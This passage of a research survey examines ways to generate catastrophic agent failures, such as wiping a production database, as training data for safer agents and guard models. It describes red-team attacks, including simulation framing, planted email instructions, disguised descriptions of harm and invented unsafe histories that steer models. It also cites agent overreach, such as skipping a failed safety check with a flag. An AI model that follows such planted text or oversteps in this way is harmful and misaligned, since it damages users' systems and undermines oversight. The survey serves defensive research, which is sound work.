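The successes are also less varied than you might expect from their number. The organisers chose the harmful action for each scenario, so 8,648 successes can cover at most a few dozen kinds of harm. Participants reused what worked. In the sample, one person wrote 63 nearly identical attacks, all based on telling the agent that it was inside a simulation, which worked across 21 scenarios and nine models.

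Both competitions led to benchmarks rather than training sets, but after the second, the organisers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models. The runs from those attacks are about as close to on-policy negatives as a red team can get without working inside the training process.

### An automated red team

*MobileGrail*, a six-part guard-model pipeline, replaces the participants with language models. It runs on 32 phone apps, most of them simulated, that record the effect of every action. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to check whether a colleague's pending invitation to a shared workspace matches the details in an email. The email also tells the agent to revoke the invitation.

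1. A proposer reads manuals for the apps, which describe what each app can do and what would count as unsafe in it. It then writes the user's request, the method of attack and the intended violation.
2. A materializer puts the scenario on the phone. It chooses from ready-made setup functions and fills in their arguments, so that the email and the invitation actually exist.
3. A planner writes a few high-level goals, such as reading the email, opening the list of invitations and comparing the two.
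4. An executor, the agent that may fail, sees the request, the goals and the screen, and chooses every tap itself.
5. A verifier compares the recorded effect of each action with what the user authorised.
6. A synthesizer studies the successful and failed runs, works out which approaches led to a violation and adds them to a library for the proposer to use next time.

The planner is there because most attacks failed without one. An agent that does not know an app may never reach the email, and so cannot obey it. In the invitation example, the plan contains nothing harmful. It brings the agent to the temptation and leaves the decision to the agent, so it reduces realism much less than a plan to use the wrong credentials would. For the staging reset, a comparable plan would be to read the configuration file, test the login and then reset the tables.

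The plan is even less of a problem for *MobileGrail* because its guard receives only the request, the screens and the actions, not the agent's prompt or reasoning. An agent trained on the same runs would have the plan in its training data, or a gap where the plan had been. A developer would have to check that the agent still makes the fatal call when the plan is missing.

The verifier marks a violation only when an action has caused one. Suppose an agent transferring money picks the wrong recipient at step 6, enters the amount at step 7, presses "Send" at step 8 and "Confirm" at step 9. If "Send" only opens a confirmation screen, step 9 is the committing step. The earlier steps are still labeled "safe", although the guard may intervene from step 6, when the agent's choice of recipient first contradicts the user's request. In the staging example, connecting to production would correspond to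 step 6 and the first drop command to step 9.

This test determines whether a violation happened, but not whether it was catastrophic. Deleting a photo without permission counts as a violation even if the photo is still in the trash. Anyone using the method for catastrophic negatives would need to add a check on severity and reversibility.

The guard's first training set contains 2,239 trajectories with 21,605 steps. About two thirds of the steps come from adversarial runs, 4,497 from harmless counterparts, and 2,913 from runs in which the agent did not follow the attack. A slightly different selection, used for reinforcement learning, has 2,091 trajectories but only 1,273 committing steps, which are the relevant examples for a developer who wants to make fatal calls less likely.

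The resulting guard, a small model that runs on the phone, recognised and blocked 76.2% of the committing steps in 210 new unsafe trajectories, compared with 64.5% for the same model with detailed instructions but no training. The share of harmless runs it interrupted fell from 75.7% to 15.7%. It did almost as well on apps absent from its training data (76.0%) as on apps included in it (76.7%), so it had not simply memorised particular screens. On a separate benchmark of 110 tasks, adding the guard cut the number of fully successful attacks on an agent from 13 to 3 and raised the number of completed tasks from 48 to 58. The agent itself received no training, so these results are evidence only that the data is useful for training guards.

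### Starting from published threats or known failures

*BraveGuard* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) also trains guard models, but starts from the security literature rather than the manuals that *MobileGrail*'s proposer uses. A search agent begins with a few terms, such as prompt injection and data exfiltration, and collects research papers and security reports. It condenses them into entries that each describe a harm, how it comes about and why the agent fails to stop. An entry might combine a destructive operation, an unsafe software installation and a failure to see how separate steps add up. For the staging example, this could become a task to install the project's dependencies, where one setup script resets whichever database is the default.

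A program turns each entry into a task, and an agent called OpenClaw carries it out with real files and commands. An annotator labels the whole run as safe or unsafe, with a short explanation that cites the evidence. Feng and colleagues keep the runs in which the agent refuses or stops, because these runs show the same threat without the harm. They then check the guard's mistakes on held-out runs from the same pipeline and generate more tasks of the kinds it got wrong.

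On AgentHazard, a benchmark of agent runs, the trained guards averaged 82.4% accuracy when GPT-5.5 was the model behind the agent, compared with 38.8% for existing guard models. The gap is less impressive than it looks because the published scores imply that about 74% of those runs were unsafe, so a guard that flagged every run would have been right about 74% of the time. The scores also imply that the new guards wrongly flagged about 42% of the safe runs. Still, the new guards caught 91% of the unsafe runs, while the two existing guards trained on *AgentDoG* data caught about 60%.

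The runs are realistic in one important way, since an agent chose every command. The labels are less useful for training an agent's policy because each one covers a whole run. A developer would have to find the committing step in the annotator's explanation before knowing which action to make less likely.

A red team can also start with an existing catastrophic trajectory and make it harder to recognise. *Enhancing Agent Safety Judgment* (Zhang and Zhu, 2026) presents ROME, a pipeline that does this to test models that judge agents' runs. ROME rewrites each of 100 known unsafe trajectories in three ways, producing 300 versions. One describes the harmful action in bland technical language, another adds a plausible but incomplete justification, and the third adds urgency, authority or social pressure.

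In one original trajectory, a user about to travel asks the agent to switch off devices to save energy, and the agent also switches off the front-door security camera. In the rewrite, the agent puts the camera into sleep mode as part of a standard energy-saving protocol. A similar rewrite of the staging reset might have the agent "refresh the primary data store" where it originally said it was wiping production.

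The bland technical versions were the hardest overall to recognise as unsafe. GPT-4o recognised only 28% of them. Newer models did better, but GPT-5 still missed 29% and Claude Opus 4.6 missed about 24%. The other rewrites had mixed effects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, scored higher on the versions with added pressure than on the originals.

ROME generates text without running anything, so the red team writes both the fatal action and the reasoning that leads to it. Rewriting can also change whether the action was wrong. In another original example, a user asks for the best note-taking app and the agent pays for one without asking. In the rewritten request, the user wants something they can start using right away, which makes a $10 purchase easier to defend. Three human experts judged difficulty, plausibility and fit with the intended type of disguise, and they largely agreed with the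 panel of models that selected the final examples. But only a single automated reviewer checked that each example was still unsafe. A few doubtful labels may be tolerable in a benchmark, but training a policy on them could teach an agent to refuse purchases that its user wanted.

### Too many attackers

The main objection to red teams is that they write the wrong mix of cases. Red teamers think like attackers, so they write cases with planted instructions and deceptive users. They seldom write cases where a well-meaning agent goes too far, as happened at PocketOS. Each project's definition of a case largely supports this objection.

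| Source | What makes a case | Room for well-meant overreach |
|---|---|---|
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | A participant tries to make the agent break a rule | None in 44 scenarios |
| Dziemian and colleagues | A participant plants instructions | None in 41 scenarios |
| *MobileGrail* | The proposer specifies a method of attack | Little or none |
| Feng and colleagues | A task is built on a published threat | Possible in about three of the six attack patterns they list |
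| Zhang and Zhu | A known unsafe run, whatever its cause | Two of the three examples they print |

Category names can hide why an agent caused harm. The 2025 competition had a category called "conflicting objectives", which suggests an agent pursuing a goal of its own. In one of its scenarios, though, a participant talks a pharmaceutical sales agent into raising the price of insulin to ten times the legal limit to increase profits. These runs cover many kinds of harm, but in all of them the agent acts because a participant persuaded it to.

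Competitions also push red teams toward planted instructions, because they pay for successful attacks and planted instructions produce them efficiently. The instructions supply the agent's motive, so the red team can write only the situation and still expect some failures. With overreach, the motive has to come from the agent. A careful agent that finds an expired password will usually stop and ask, and the red team then earns nothing.

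ROME is the exception because its source material already included overreach. That suggests the first remedy, giving the red team a brief drawn from a real incident. For PocketOS, the brief would list the four conditions in the specification and add a rule that nothing in the environment may tell the agent to do the harmful thing. The writers could still vary why staging fails, where the powerful credential turns up and why using it might seem reasonable. Situations without an attacker can produce failures, as the *AURA-Eval* items with no safe path did, though some of those failures were much milder than wiping a database.

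A second remedy is to set quotas by cause and pay red teams to fill them. Feng and colleagues already steer each new round towards the risks, attack patterns and tools that their guard handles badly, and adding cause to that list would be a small change. Quotas cannot make an agent overreach, though. If the situation alone does not lead it to do so, the writers will have to supply a plan and, if that fails, write the action themselves. The rarest and most wanted negatives are therefore likely to be the least realistic. Each record's generator field should list the parts the red team wrote, so that a developer can later check whether the scripted negatives helped.

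Quotas also raise the price. The competitions cost about $2.80 and $4.60 in prize money per success, not counting the participants' unpaid time, the judging or the cost of running the models, but participants could use whatever attacks they found easiest. If a quarter of a 3,000-example set had to be overreach, people would need to write 750 examples. At the 26 minutes per example that Ziegler and colleagues measured for their last classifier, that would take 325 hours. Database sessions with forty tool calls would probably take longer to write, since those contractors were writing only a few sentences of fiction.

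## Letting weaker or less restricted models make the catastrophic call

Some models fail catastrophically without a red team scripting the failure. A developer can give such a model the staging reset task, let it work, and keep the runs in which it wipes production. The model chooses its own commands in response to real tool results, so nobody has to guess what a failing agent would type. Whether its failures resemble those of the agent in training is an open question.

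That depends on why the borrowed model fails, and people often confuse four kinds of generator here.

- **A less capable model blunders.** It loads the production address at step 3, loses track of it, and runs the reset script against it at step 15.
- **An older or less robust model gives way under pressure.** It can do the reset properly, but it obeys a planted comment that gives the production address as the new staging address. It may also give in to a shortcut and use the production credentials because the staging password has expired.
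- **An uncensored model complies.** It drops the production tables when the user asks for that, where an ordinary model might refuse.
- **A capable model plays a part.** The developer tells it to behave as an unsafe agent would, and it wipes production for whatever reason the script supplies.

The table gives a rough judgement of which causes of danger each generator can represent.

| Generator | Overeager behaviour | Honest mistake | Prompt injection | Misaligned goal |
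|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less capable model | Rarely, since it has to find the shortcut first | Yes, mostly easy ones | Yes, if it gets as far as the planted text | No |
| Older or less robust model | Yes | Some | Yes | No |
| Uncensored model | No more than the original model | No more than the original model | Only where the original would have refused the planted request | No |
| Capable model playing a part | Acted | Acted, though the model knows the right answer | Acted | Acted |

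Overreach takes some skill. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent whose deployment failed a safety check retried with a flag that skips the check, and a weak model may not know about such a flag. A recent predecessor of the agent being trained is a better source of catastrophic trajectories, since GPT-5.6 Sol still took destructive actions in the workplace tasks where GPT-6 Astra took none.

The uncensored model is the worst fit of the four. Removing a model's refusals doesn't make it careless, so it has no special reason to touch production when a user asks it to reset staging. If the user asks it to wipe production, the user has authorised the call, so the run is misuse and falls outside the definition of a catastrophic action. The agent should refuse a malicious request but carry out the staging reset on the right server, so a training set full of malicious requests could teach it to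 refuse database work.

An actor can cover every cause, and is the only one of the four that can portray a misaligned goal. But it has to fake honest mistakes. For example, a model that knows `db-main-2` is the production server has to write as if it didn't, and its reasoning may reveal that it knows.

### Finding a strong agent's failures with weaker versions of it

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, avoided much of this problem by using weak agents to find where failures happen, then having the strong agent act in those situations. Their agents were simulated controllers rather than language models. One drove a car and failed if it hit a wall, and the other kept a humanoid body standing and failed if it fell. After about 300,000 training episodes, a typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, close to the rate assumed for the production reset.

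The method has four steps:

1. During training, record the starting conditions of each episode (the shape of the track or the pose of the body), how far training has progressed, and whether the agent fails. Early versions fail often, so this gives plenty of failures.
2. Train a neural network to predict failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training.
3. Draw many new starting conditions and run the finished agent on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure.
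4. Repeat until the agent fails.

The median humanoid agent failed after 33 episodes chosen this way. The median driving agent failed after 5, compared with about 1,000 under random testing. The median reduction in episodes was 3,100-fold for the humanoid and 198-fold for driving. Finding a humanoid failure took 6 minutes instead of 77 hours, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a failure probability that splits into two factors,

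f(x, θ) = g(x) h(θ),

where g(x) is the difficulty of starting condition x and h(θ) is the general unreliability of agent θ. If an early agent is 100 times as unreliable as the finished one, it supplies 100 times as many failures from which to learn g. The predictor may misjudge h badly without harm, because h doesn't affect which starting conditions look worst. Real agents won't split this neatly. If the finished agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones, g is no guide, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge.

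Rerunning the finished agent on the exact starting conditions where earlier versions had failed usually beat random testing on the humanoid, but in one case it found no failures because the agent had learned to handle all the old cases. In driving, the few old cases that could still arise produced no failures either. Weak agents' failures were therefore more useful for learning what makes a situation hard than for replaying.

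For the staging reset, a developer could run an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the agent saved partway through training, on thousands of variants of the task. A predictor trained on the results would learn which features, perhaps expired passwords or misleading server names, are associated with the agent wiping the production database. The developer would then run the current agent on the variants with the highest predicted risk. Any failures would be on-policy because the current agent produced them. A 3,100-fold gain would raise a failure rate of one in 100,000 to about one in 32, but that is optimistic because a starting pose is much easier to describe in numbers than a company's servers and files.

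Concentrating on the cases that look worst could miss other kinds of failure. Uesato and colleagues tested for this indirectly by using the predictor to estimate the humanoid's overall failure rate. They needed 15,000 episodes for a reliable estimate, compared with 510,000 under random testing. The estimate would have been far less stable if the predictor had missed a large group of failures. Their study was entirely about evaluation, and they did not train a guard model or a policy on the failures they found, though they mention training as a possible use.

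### A pipeline that borrows two kinds of model

In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let other models take the harmful actions. Their system, TRIAD, includes a guard model called Tri-Guard that checks each action an agent proposes. They used all the data described here to train the guard and did not train the agents it protects.

The pipeline starts with 5,288 tasks. Harmless tasks, simulated tools and templates for planted instructions come from InjecAgent. Harmful tasks come from AgentAlign, a collection of harmless and harmful tasks for agents, and from two sets of harmful chat requests, JailbreakBench and HarmBench. GPT-5.4 turns the chat requests into tasks that need tools. It also merges short tasks that share a set of tools into longer ones, so that an attacker has more tool results in which to plant an instruction.

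Agents then carry out the tasks. For tasks with instructions planted in the user's request or in a tool result, Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o because it follows such instructions at a moderate rate. It therefore produces both hijacked runs and runs in which it ignores the planted instruction and finishes the user's task. A moderate rate also makes it easier to get both outcomes on the same task. If a model follows the planted instruction with probability p, two runs of the same task end differently with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 42% when p is 0.3 and about 1% when p is 0.005, which is roughly the rate at which Claude Opus 4.5 failed in the second Gray Swan competition.

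For openly harmful tasks, the pipeline used an uncensored version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, along with Grok-4.2-Fast, a commercial model that the team judged more likely to comply.

The labels depend on what the agent did with its tools:

| What happened | Label | What the guard should tell the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did the user's harmless task | Proceed | Carry on |
| A planted instruction hijacked a harmless task | Update | Drop the harmful part and finish the task |
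| The agent carried out a harmful request | Refuse | Stop |

GPT-5.4 then wrote an explanation and a decision for each run, and the team discarded the runs where its decision disagreed with the label. They trained Tri-Guard, a 9-billion-parameter model, on the rest.

Reading labels from tool calls works well when the attacker's goal requires a tool that the user's task doesn't need. But in the staging reset, both outcomes use the same database client, and only the address differs. The labeller would have to check the call's arguments and find out which server the address points to. Like *MobileGrail*'s verifier, TRIAD's labels don't account for severity.

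In tests with planted instructions on four agents, attacks succeeded 74.5% of the time without a guard and 10.4% with Tri-Guard. They succeeded only 5.5% of the time when the guard was the same 9-billion-parameter model without the training. However, the training raised the share of user tasks that the agents completed under attack from 26.4% to 68.6%. The borrowed failures therefore did not make this guard better at stopping attacks, but together with the harmless runs and GPT-5.4's explanations, they taught it to let the user's task continue when it stopped an attack.

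### How often uncensored models comply

Uncensored models are easy to find. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security company 10a Labs, counted 3,471 original uncensored models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. It also cites Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a survey of 8,608 uncensored models that measured 74.1% compliance with unsafe requests. Size made little difference in that survey, and some 14-billion-parameter versions complied at least as often as 70-billion-parameter ones.

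The average doesn't show the large differences between models. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared four small models with their uncensored versions on two sets of harmful prompts. The table gives the share of prompts each model refused.

| Model | First set, original | First set, uncensored | Second set, original | Second set, uncensored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
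| Qwen2.5-3B | 96% | 6% | 90% | 10% |
| Mistral0.3-7B | 95% | 47% | 86% | 46% |
| Gemma3-4B | 98% | 75% | 88% | 24% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 98% | 79% | 82% | 58% |

A developer who labelled every output of the uncensored LLaMA as a negative would mislabel most of the first set. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an Nvidia model, describes a safer procedure for chat data. It collects potentially unsafe answers from five open models, some of them prompted with known jailbreaks, and keeps only those classified as unsafe. The resulting pairs are meant for training reward models. For an agent, executed tool calls could be used instead of a classifier to check whether an output is unsafe.

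Uncensoring may also be unnecessary. Yu and colleagues found that ordinary models refused less often when they worked as agents with web search. On the second set, the original Mistral model's refusals fell from 86% to 47% in one such setup, close to the uncensored version's 46% without search. The requests were for harmful text and harmful web tasks, so the figures are weak evidence of how often any of the models would reset the wrong database. Many uncensored models would also struggle with a forty-step job, since 41% of those in 10a Labs' collection have 3 to 8 billion parameters.

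### Getting the call in the agent's own words

A borrowed model has its own habits, which can make the negatives easy to spot and can also make them less useful as training data. The probability that an agent makes a particular catastrophic call is the probability that it chooses the catastrophe, multiplied by the probability that it then words the call that way. Suppose the agent picks production once in a thousand runs and, when it does, uses a certain reset command one time in five. That exact call has a probability of one in 5,000. If another model writes the call in a form the agent would use in only one in a million such cases, the probability is one in a billion. Training the agent to make that form even less likely may barely change how often it makes the call in its usual wording.

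It would help if the agent itself wrote the catastrophic call, and *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) suggests a way to get it to do so. The study uses 100 scenarios in ten fields, including healthcare, finance and cybersecurity. Each scenario lists three harmful actions that the model has supposedly just taken, then offers two safe and two unsafe next steps. With a neutral instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 never chose an unsafe step. With one sentence added to the instruction, they chose an unsafe step in 91% to 98% of scenarios.

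The invented history and the added sentence worked only in combination. When the earlier actions were all safe, all 17 models made unsafe choices at most 8% of the time, even with the same sentence added. The number of unsafe actions needed in the history varied by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of unsafe choices rose from 4% to 100% after one unsafe action. Sonnet 4.6 reached 44% after one and 98% after two, while GPT-5.5 stayed at 3% or below after one and rose to 76% after two.

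Smaller models from the same companies usually avoided unsafe steps. With the full unsafe history and the added sentence, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose one in 14% of scenarios and GPT-5.4 nano in 7%. Rodríguez Salgado suggests that the larger models are more susceptible because they are better at continuing a pattern. If so, very capable agents, which produce the fewest natural failures, may be the easiest to steer this way.

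To use this for the staging reset, a developer would add a sentence of invented misconduct to the prefix, have the agent write the next call, and then delete that sentence from the record. The command, its options and its layout would come from the policy being trained, but the call would still be off-policy, as it is when a developer deletes a red team's plan.

The invented history is harder to handle. If it stays, the negative teaches the agent to stop a run that has already gone wrong. That is useful, but at PocketOS the agent needed to avoid the first bad step. If the developer deletes the history, the call may refer to things that never happened, or the agent's reasoning may explain the call as a continuation of them. One possible check is to recompute the call's probability at the cleaned prefix. If the agent's own wording has become very unlikely there, most of the benefit is lost.

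*History Anchors* is a benchmark and did not train any guards or agents. The models picked an option from a list with their reasoning switched off and executed nothing. The histories were short summaries rather than real logs. The models also tended to go too far. In one scenario, a student has been discarding inconvenient survey responses, and the adviser asks for the raw data. Thirteen models chose an unsafe step, and nine of them chose the worst one, backdating a document to justify the exclusions. An agent steered like this might wipe production and then delete the backups, which few well-meaning agents would do.

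### What a stronger model can learn from weak outputs

The evidence so far concerns how to obtain failures, not whether training on another model's failures improves the agent. The most relevant experiments on that question come from general training on preference pairs. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even when both are worse than its own.

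The main experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model over answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for training on preference pairs. The trained model's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training instead on the original Tülu 3 pairs, which contained answers from much stronger models scored by GPT-4o, raised the average to 63.0.

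Another of their tests is closer to using a weak model's blunders as negatives. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers over those of a 3B Llama model, and its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the preference lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but the training data contained no answers better than the model's own, so all of the improvement came from the contrast between the two models' answers.

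Training on the contrast between safe and catastrophic runs can also teach the agent unintended differences between them. Geng and colleagues trained a model to prefer answers with three bold headings over answers with two, and the number it wrote per answer rose from about six to 81. The number of headings was the only consistent difference between the preferred and rejected answers. If a weak model's catastrophic runs are also shorter or clumsier than the agent's safe ones, the agent may learn that difference as well.

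Strong rejected answers caused a different problem. The student got worse when the rejected answers came from 14- or 32-billion-parameter models and the preferred ones from a 72-billion-parameter model. Geng and colleagues suspect that training suppressed behaviour that was better than the student's own. Training on a capable model's catastrophic run could have a similar effect if the run is labelled bad only as a whole, because the work before the committing step may be excellent.

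### Whether this carries over to safety

Geng and colleagues also tested safety, and the results are a reason for caution. Higher scores in the table are safer.

| Training pairs | Refusing unsafe requests | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 96.2 | 90.1 |
| Llama 3B preferred over 1B | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B preferred over 0.5B | 96.1 | 89.2 |
| Qwen 3B preferred over 1.5B | 96.3 | 74.7 |
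| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 95.6 | 79.1 |

The pair that improved general ability the most also reduced jailbreak resistance the most. Geng and colleagues point out that the larger Qwen model was easier to jailbreak than the smaller one (57.6 against 71.1), so the pairs may have taught the student to prefer the model that was less safe on this measure. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the larger Llama model was harder to jailbreak than the smaller one, yet the student that learned from that pair still lost eight points. As Geng and colleagues also suggest, the general decline in jailbreak resistance more likely came from the prompts, which were not chosen to bring out differences in safety.

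Model size can't be used to choose which run to reject as a catastrophic negative. A weak agent may leave production untouched because it never found the credentials, while a stronger one finds and uses them. The label for each pair has to be based on what the agents did in the two runs, starting from a prefix where the catastrophe was possible.

The theory behind the hypothesis gives another reason for doubt. Geng and colleagues analyse a simple classifier, the student, which learns to prefer the labels of one teacher over those of a worse one. Let α₀ measure how closely the student matches the ideal classifier, with 1 a perfect match, and let α_c and α_r do the same for the better and worse teachers. The useful signal is

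(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²).

The signal comes with noise from errors that the student shares with the teachers by chance. As the student approaches the ideal, the signal shrinks with the square of the student's remaining error, while the largest possible noise shrinks only in proportion to that error. By this formula, cutting the error rate from one in ten to one in 100,000 makes the signal about 10,000 times weaker relative to the worst-case noise. The formula is for linear classifiers, not language models, and in high dimensions the noise is usually much smaller than the worst case. Still, the gains in the experiments came from skills with plenty of room to improve, and an agent that almost never wipes a database has very little room. Training at prefixes where the agent fails fairly often should help.

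More direct tests come from chat models. As a baseline for a different method, *QA-LIGN* (2025) trained a policy on 1,600 harmful prompts, using an answer from Llama 3.1 8B as the preferred response and one from its uncensored version as the rejected response. Smaller training batches could make the model safer, but also considerably less helpful on innocent prompts. This is one of the few cases in which an uncensored model's outputs served as negatives for a policy, though the harm was in the text and no agent acted.

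*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three failed attempts to use DPO to stop a Brazilian Portuguese model with about a billion parameters from complying with harmful requests. One used pairs from an existing dataset. Another used pairs that the model had generated itself, and the model became almost perfect at telling the good answers from the bad ones, but the answers it wrote did not change at all. The model and dataset were small, so this doesn't show that the approach fails in general, only that writing negatives in the policy's own style doesn't guarantee success. A developer has to run the trained agent on the staging reset, because its ability to rank the two resets correctly may have no effect on which one it performs.

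*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) samples several answers to each prompt from the policy being trained, rather than borrowing them from another model. At this stage, the policy has learned to follow instructions but has had no explicit safety training. Reward and cost models then pick the preferred and rejected answers. Both answers are meant to be natural for the policy, so that it doesn't learn a refusal it would seldom produce by itself.

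An agent that has already had safety training fails too rarely to produce enough catastrophic trajectories, but an earlier checkpoint of the same agent might. The checkpoint shares most of the agent's habits, fails more often and doesn't need a script. It is probably the best model to use first. An older model can then produce failures caused by planted instructions, and a model scripted to fail can cover the causes that affect neither.

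## Editing a harmless trajectory into a destructive one

An earlier checkpoint or an older model produces a negative trajectory only when it fails. Successful runs are much easier to find than failures, and a small edit can turn many of them into catastrophic ones.

Edited trajectories are more realistic when the seeds are the agent's own runs, because nearly the whole trajectory is then on-policy, but they cover a narrower range of situations. A run where nothing went wrong contains no expired password or stray access token, so changing one address won't reproduce what happened at PocketOS. A developer who wants that kind of negative needs seeds in which something failed in staging and the agent handled it properly.

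### Perturbed drives

The best-documented use of edits to train a policy, rather than a guard model, comes from self-driving cars. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) trained a network on about 60 days of expert driving to predict the path a car should follow. The expert data contained no collisions, and a network that only imitated the experts would get stuck behind a parked car or run into it.

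To create examples of bad driving, the researchers took a stretch of expert driving and kept its start and end. Near the midpoint, they shifted the car by up to half a metre along each axis and turned it by up to 60 degrees. A program then fitted a smooth path through the altered point and rejected paths that curved too sharply to be practical. Some of the remaining paths ran off the road or into other cars, which the researchers deliberately kept.

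They also added penalties for bad outcomes. The collision penalty was

(1/WH) Σ B(x, y) · Obj(x, y),

where the sum runs over the pixels of a W × H map seen from above. B is the predicted probability that the car covers a pixel, and Obj is 1 if another road user or vehicle occupies it and 0 otherwise. A similar penalty applied to pixels off the road. With expert data alone, the collision penalty would have worked only early in training, because the network soon learns to predict paths that hit nothing. The perturbed drives kept supplying collisions.

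Bansal and colleagues compared five versions of the network in 20 simulated encounters with a parked car.

| Version | Collisions with the parked car |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | About half |
| With perturbed drives | About half |
| With perturbed drives and penalties | About half |
| The same, with half the weight on imitation | About half |
| The same, with no imitation on a random half of the examples | 10% |

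The penalties made little difference to collisions while the network was also learning to imitate every perturbed drive. The last version drove far better than the version trained only to imitate, but it predicted the experts' recorded paths less accurately. It also sometimes grazed the edge of the road when it came up fast behind a slow car and tried to squeeze past.

The developer must therefore not train an agent to imitate the edited part of a run. Ordinary fine-tuning on whole transcripts would do that, so the developer has to leave the catastrophic call out of the imitation objective and only penalise it. Bansal and colleagues also gave perturbed drives a tenth of the weight of real ones, to avoid teaching the network to drive that way.

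The analogy with driving doesn't extend to the penalty, because a program can compute how far a proposed path overlaps with another car, but no formula measures how harmful a drop command is. An agent's training depends instead on the label attached to each edited call, so a wrong label damages the training.

### Editing by program

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceSafe*, set out a procedure for editing the runs of language-model agents. They used it to build a benchmark for guard models and trained neither guards nor agents. Their procedure works as follows:

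1. Run five different models on multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool use. Keep only runs with 100% execution accuracy.
2. Go through each run in order. Skip everything except the agent's tool calls, and skip any call to a tool that the agent has already used in that run.
3. At each remaining call, consider all 12 types of risk in turn and check whether the edit would be possible and plausible there.
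4. If it would, copy the run up to and including that call, and discard the rest.
5. Make the edit with program code. A language model may supply the payload, such as an invented value or a believable name for a tool that doesn't exist, but the code inserts, replaces or deletes it.
6. Save the result with its type of risk and the position of the edit.

A run that uses five different tools can yield up to 60 edited versions this way. Chen and colleagues sampled 90 for each type of risk, or 1,080 in total.

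The plausibility check rejects many nonsensical edits, such as a database attack inserted into a field that takes only numbers. It also looks for tools that have no use for the leaked information, so that the leak is unambiguous. For example, the edited agent might pass a system password to a weather service.

Chen and colleagues used a program to change one field instead of letting a model rewrite whole runs, for two reasons. Free-form rewriting tends to produce artificial behaviour, whereas changing one field leaves the rest as the original agent wrote it. The edit also shows which step changed, so finding the error doesn't require human labelling, which is expensive for long runs, or a language model judge, which would be circular. They still used the open model gpt-oss-120b for some of the plausibility checks, and a model to remove details from some user requests.

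A developer who wants catastrophic negatives can reuse the procedure but not the list of risks. None of the 12 types involves destroying data, and some are as mild as a missing note about whether a field takes text or numbers. In at least six types, the agent's call stays the same and only the context around it changes. One edit plants a malicious instruction in a web page that the agent has just read, and the record ends there. A guard should flag this, but the agent hasn't done anything wrong yet, so policy training has no bad action to discourage.

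TraceSafe's rule about using each tool only once also works poorly for coding agents, which often do almost everything through a single shell tool. In the staging reset, the agent's first shell command might read the configuration file and its fifth might drop the tables, but the rule would allow an edit only to the first. A better rule would allow edits to the first command of each kind, such as the first that deletes something or the first that connects to another server.

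### Truncating or completing the run

Chen and colleagues cut each run at the edit because the later steps were recorded without it. Suppose the original step 5 dropped the staging tables, and the edit makes the agent drop the production tables instead. The original step 6 may still load test data into a staging database that it treats as empty, although the edited run never emptied it. Cutting the run removes this contradiction, but it also removes any evidence of what the edited call did.

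Another option is to write a new ending. Liu, Zhang and colleagues did this in *TrajAD* (2026) to train a verifier, a model that finds the step at which a run first goes wrong. They began with 34,436 successful runs in areas such as mathematics, coding and web browsing. In each run, they altered one step, usually somewhere in the middle, and had a language model write the remaining steps so that they followed from the error. This succeeded for 31,742 runs, which they combined with their originals to make a dataset of 63,484 trajectories.

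The errors are mostly inefficiencies and failed tasks, but one type resembles overeager behaviour. To produce it, Liu and colleagues inserted a message that the task was complete, then told the model to ignore it and carry on. In the staging example, the agent might finish the reset and then "tidy up" other databases.

Human reviewers checked 500 examples and agreed with the recorded position of the error 94.5% of the time. If that rate holds for the whole dataset, about 1,700 of the edited runs have the wrong step marked. This is probably acceptable for training a verifier, but in policy training each wrong position would discourage a harmless action and fail to discourage the harmful one.

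The trained verifier both located and described the error in 53.8% of cases, while untrained models did so in less than 10%. Liu and colleagues required the description because models could identify the right step up to about 71.5% of the time, often without recognising what was wrong with it. The positions of the edits may have been partly predictable, which would be an artefact.

A model that completes a run also has to invent the tool results. After a drop command on production, it would have to make up the server's reply, the state of staging and any later error messages. The ending may be coherent but describe events that could not have happened.

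*Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2025) introduces *AuraGen*, which produces training data for a guard that reviews a plan before the agent acts. A model writes a harmless plan, and *AuraGen* adds a risk with a known category and an adjustable difficulty. Because no agent has carried out the plan, there are no results to invent. *AuraGen* adds the risk in one of four ways, shown here with versions of the staging reset.

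| Method | What happens to the plan | Staging example |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | One action changes | The drop command names production |
| Multiple steps | A series of neighbouring actions changes | The agent turns off backups, then drops the production tables |
| New branch | The plan stops partway and takes a harmful course to the end | The agent reads the credentials and uploads them to an outside server |
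| Bridged branch | The middle changes but the final action stays | The agent wipes production, then reports that staging is ready |

Only the new-branch method discards all the original later steps, so the other three methods can leave a plan that no longer makes sense. Huang and colleagues trained a reward model to score each altered plan from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including whether later actions still follow from earlier ones and whether the risk matches its label. A filter then discards the weaker plans. It can catch a plan that contradicts itself, but it can't show that the dangerous call would have worked.

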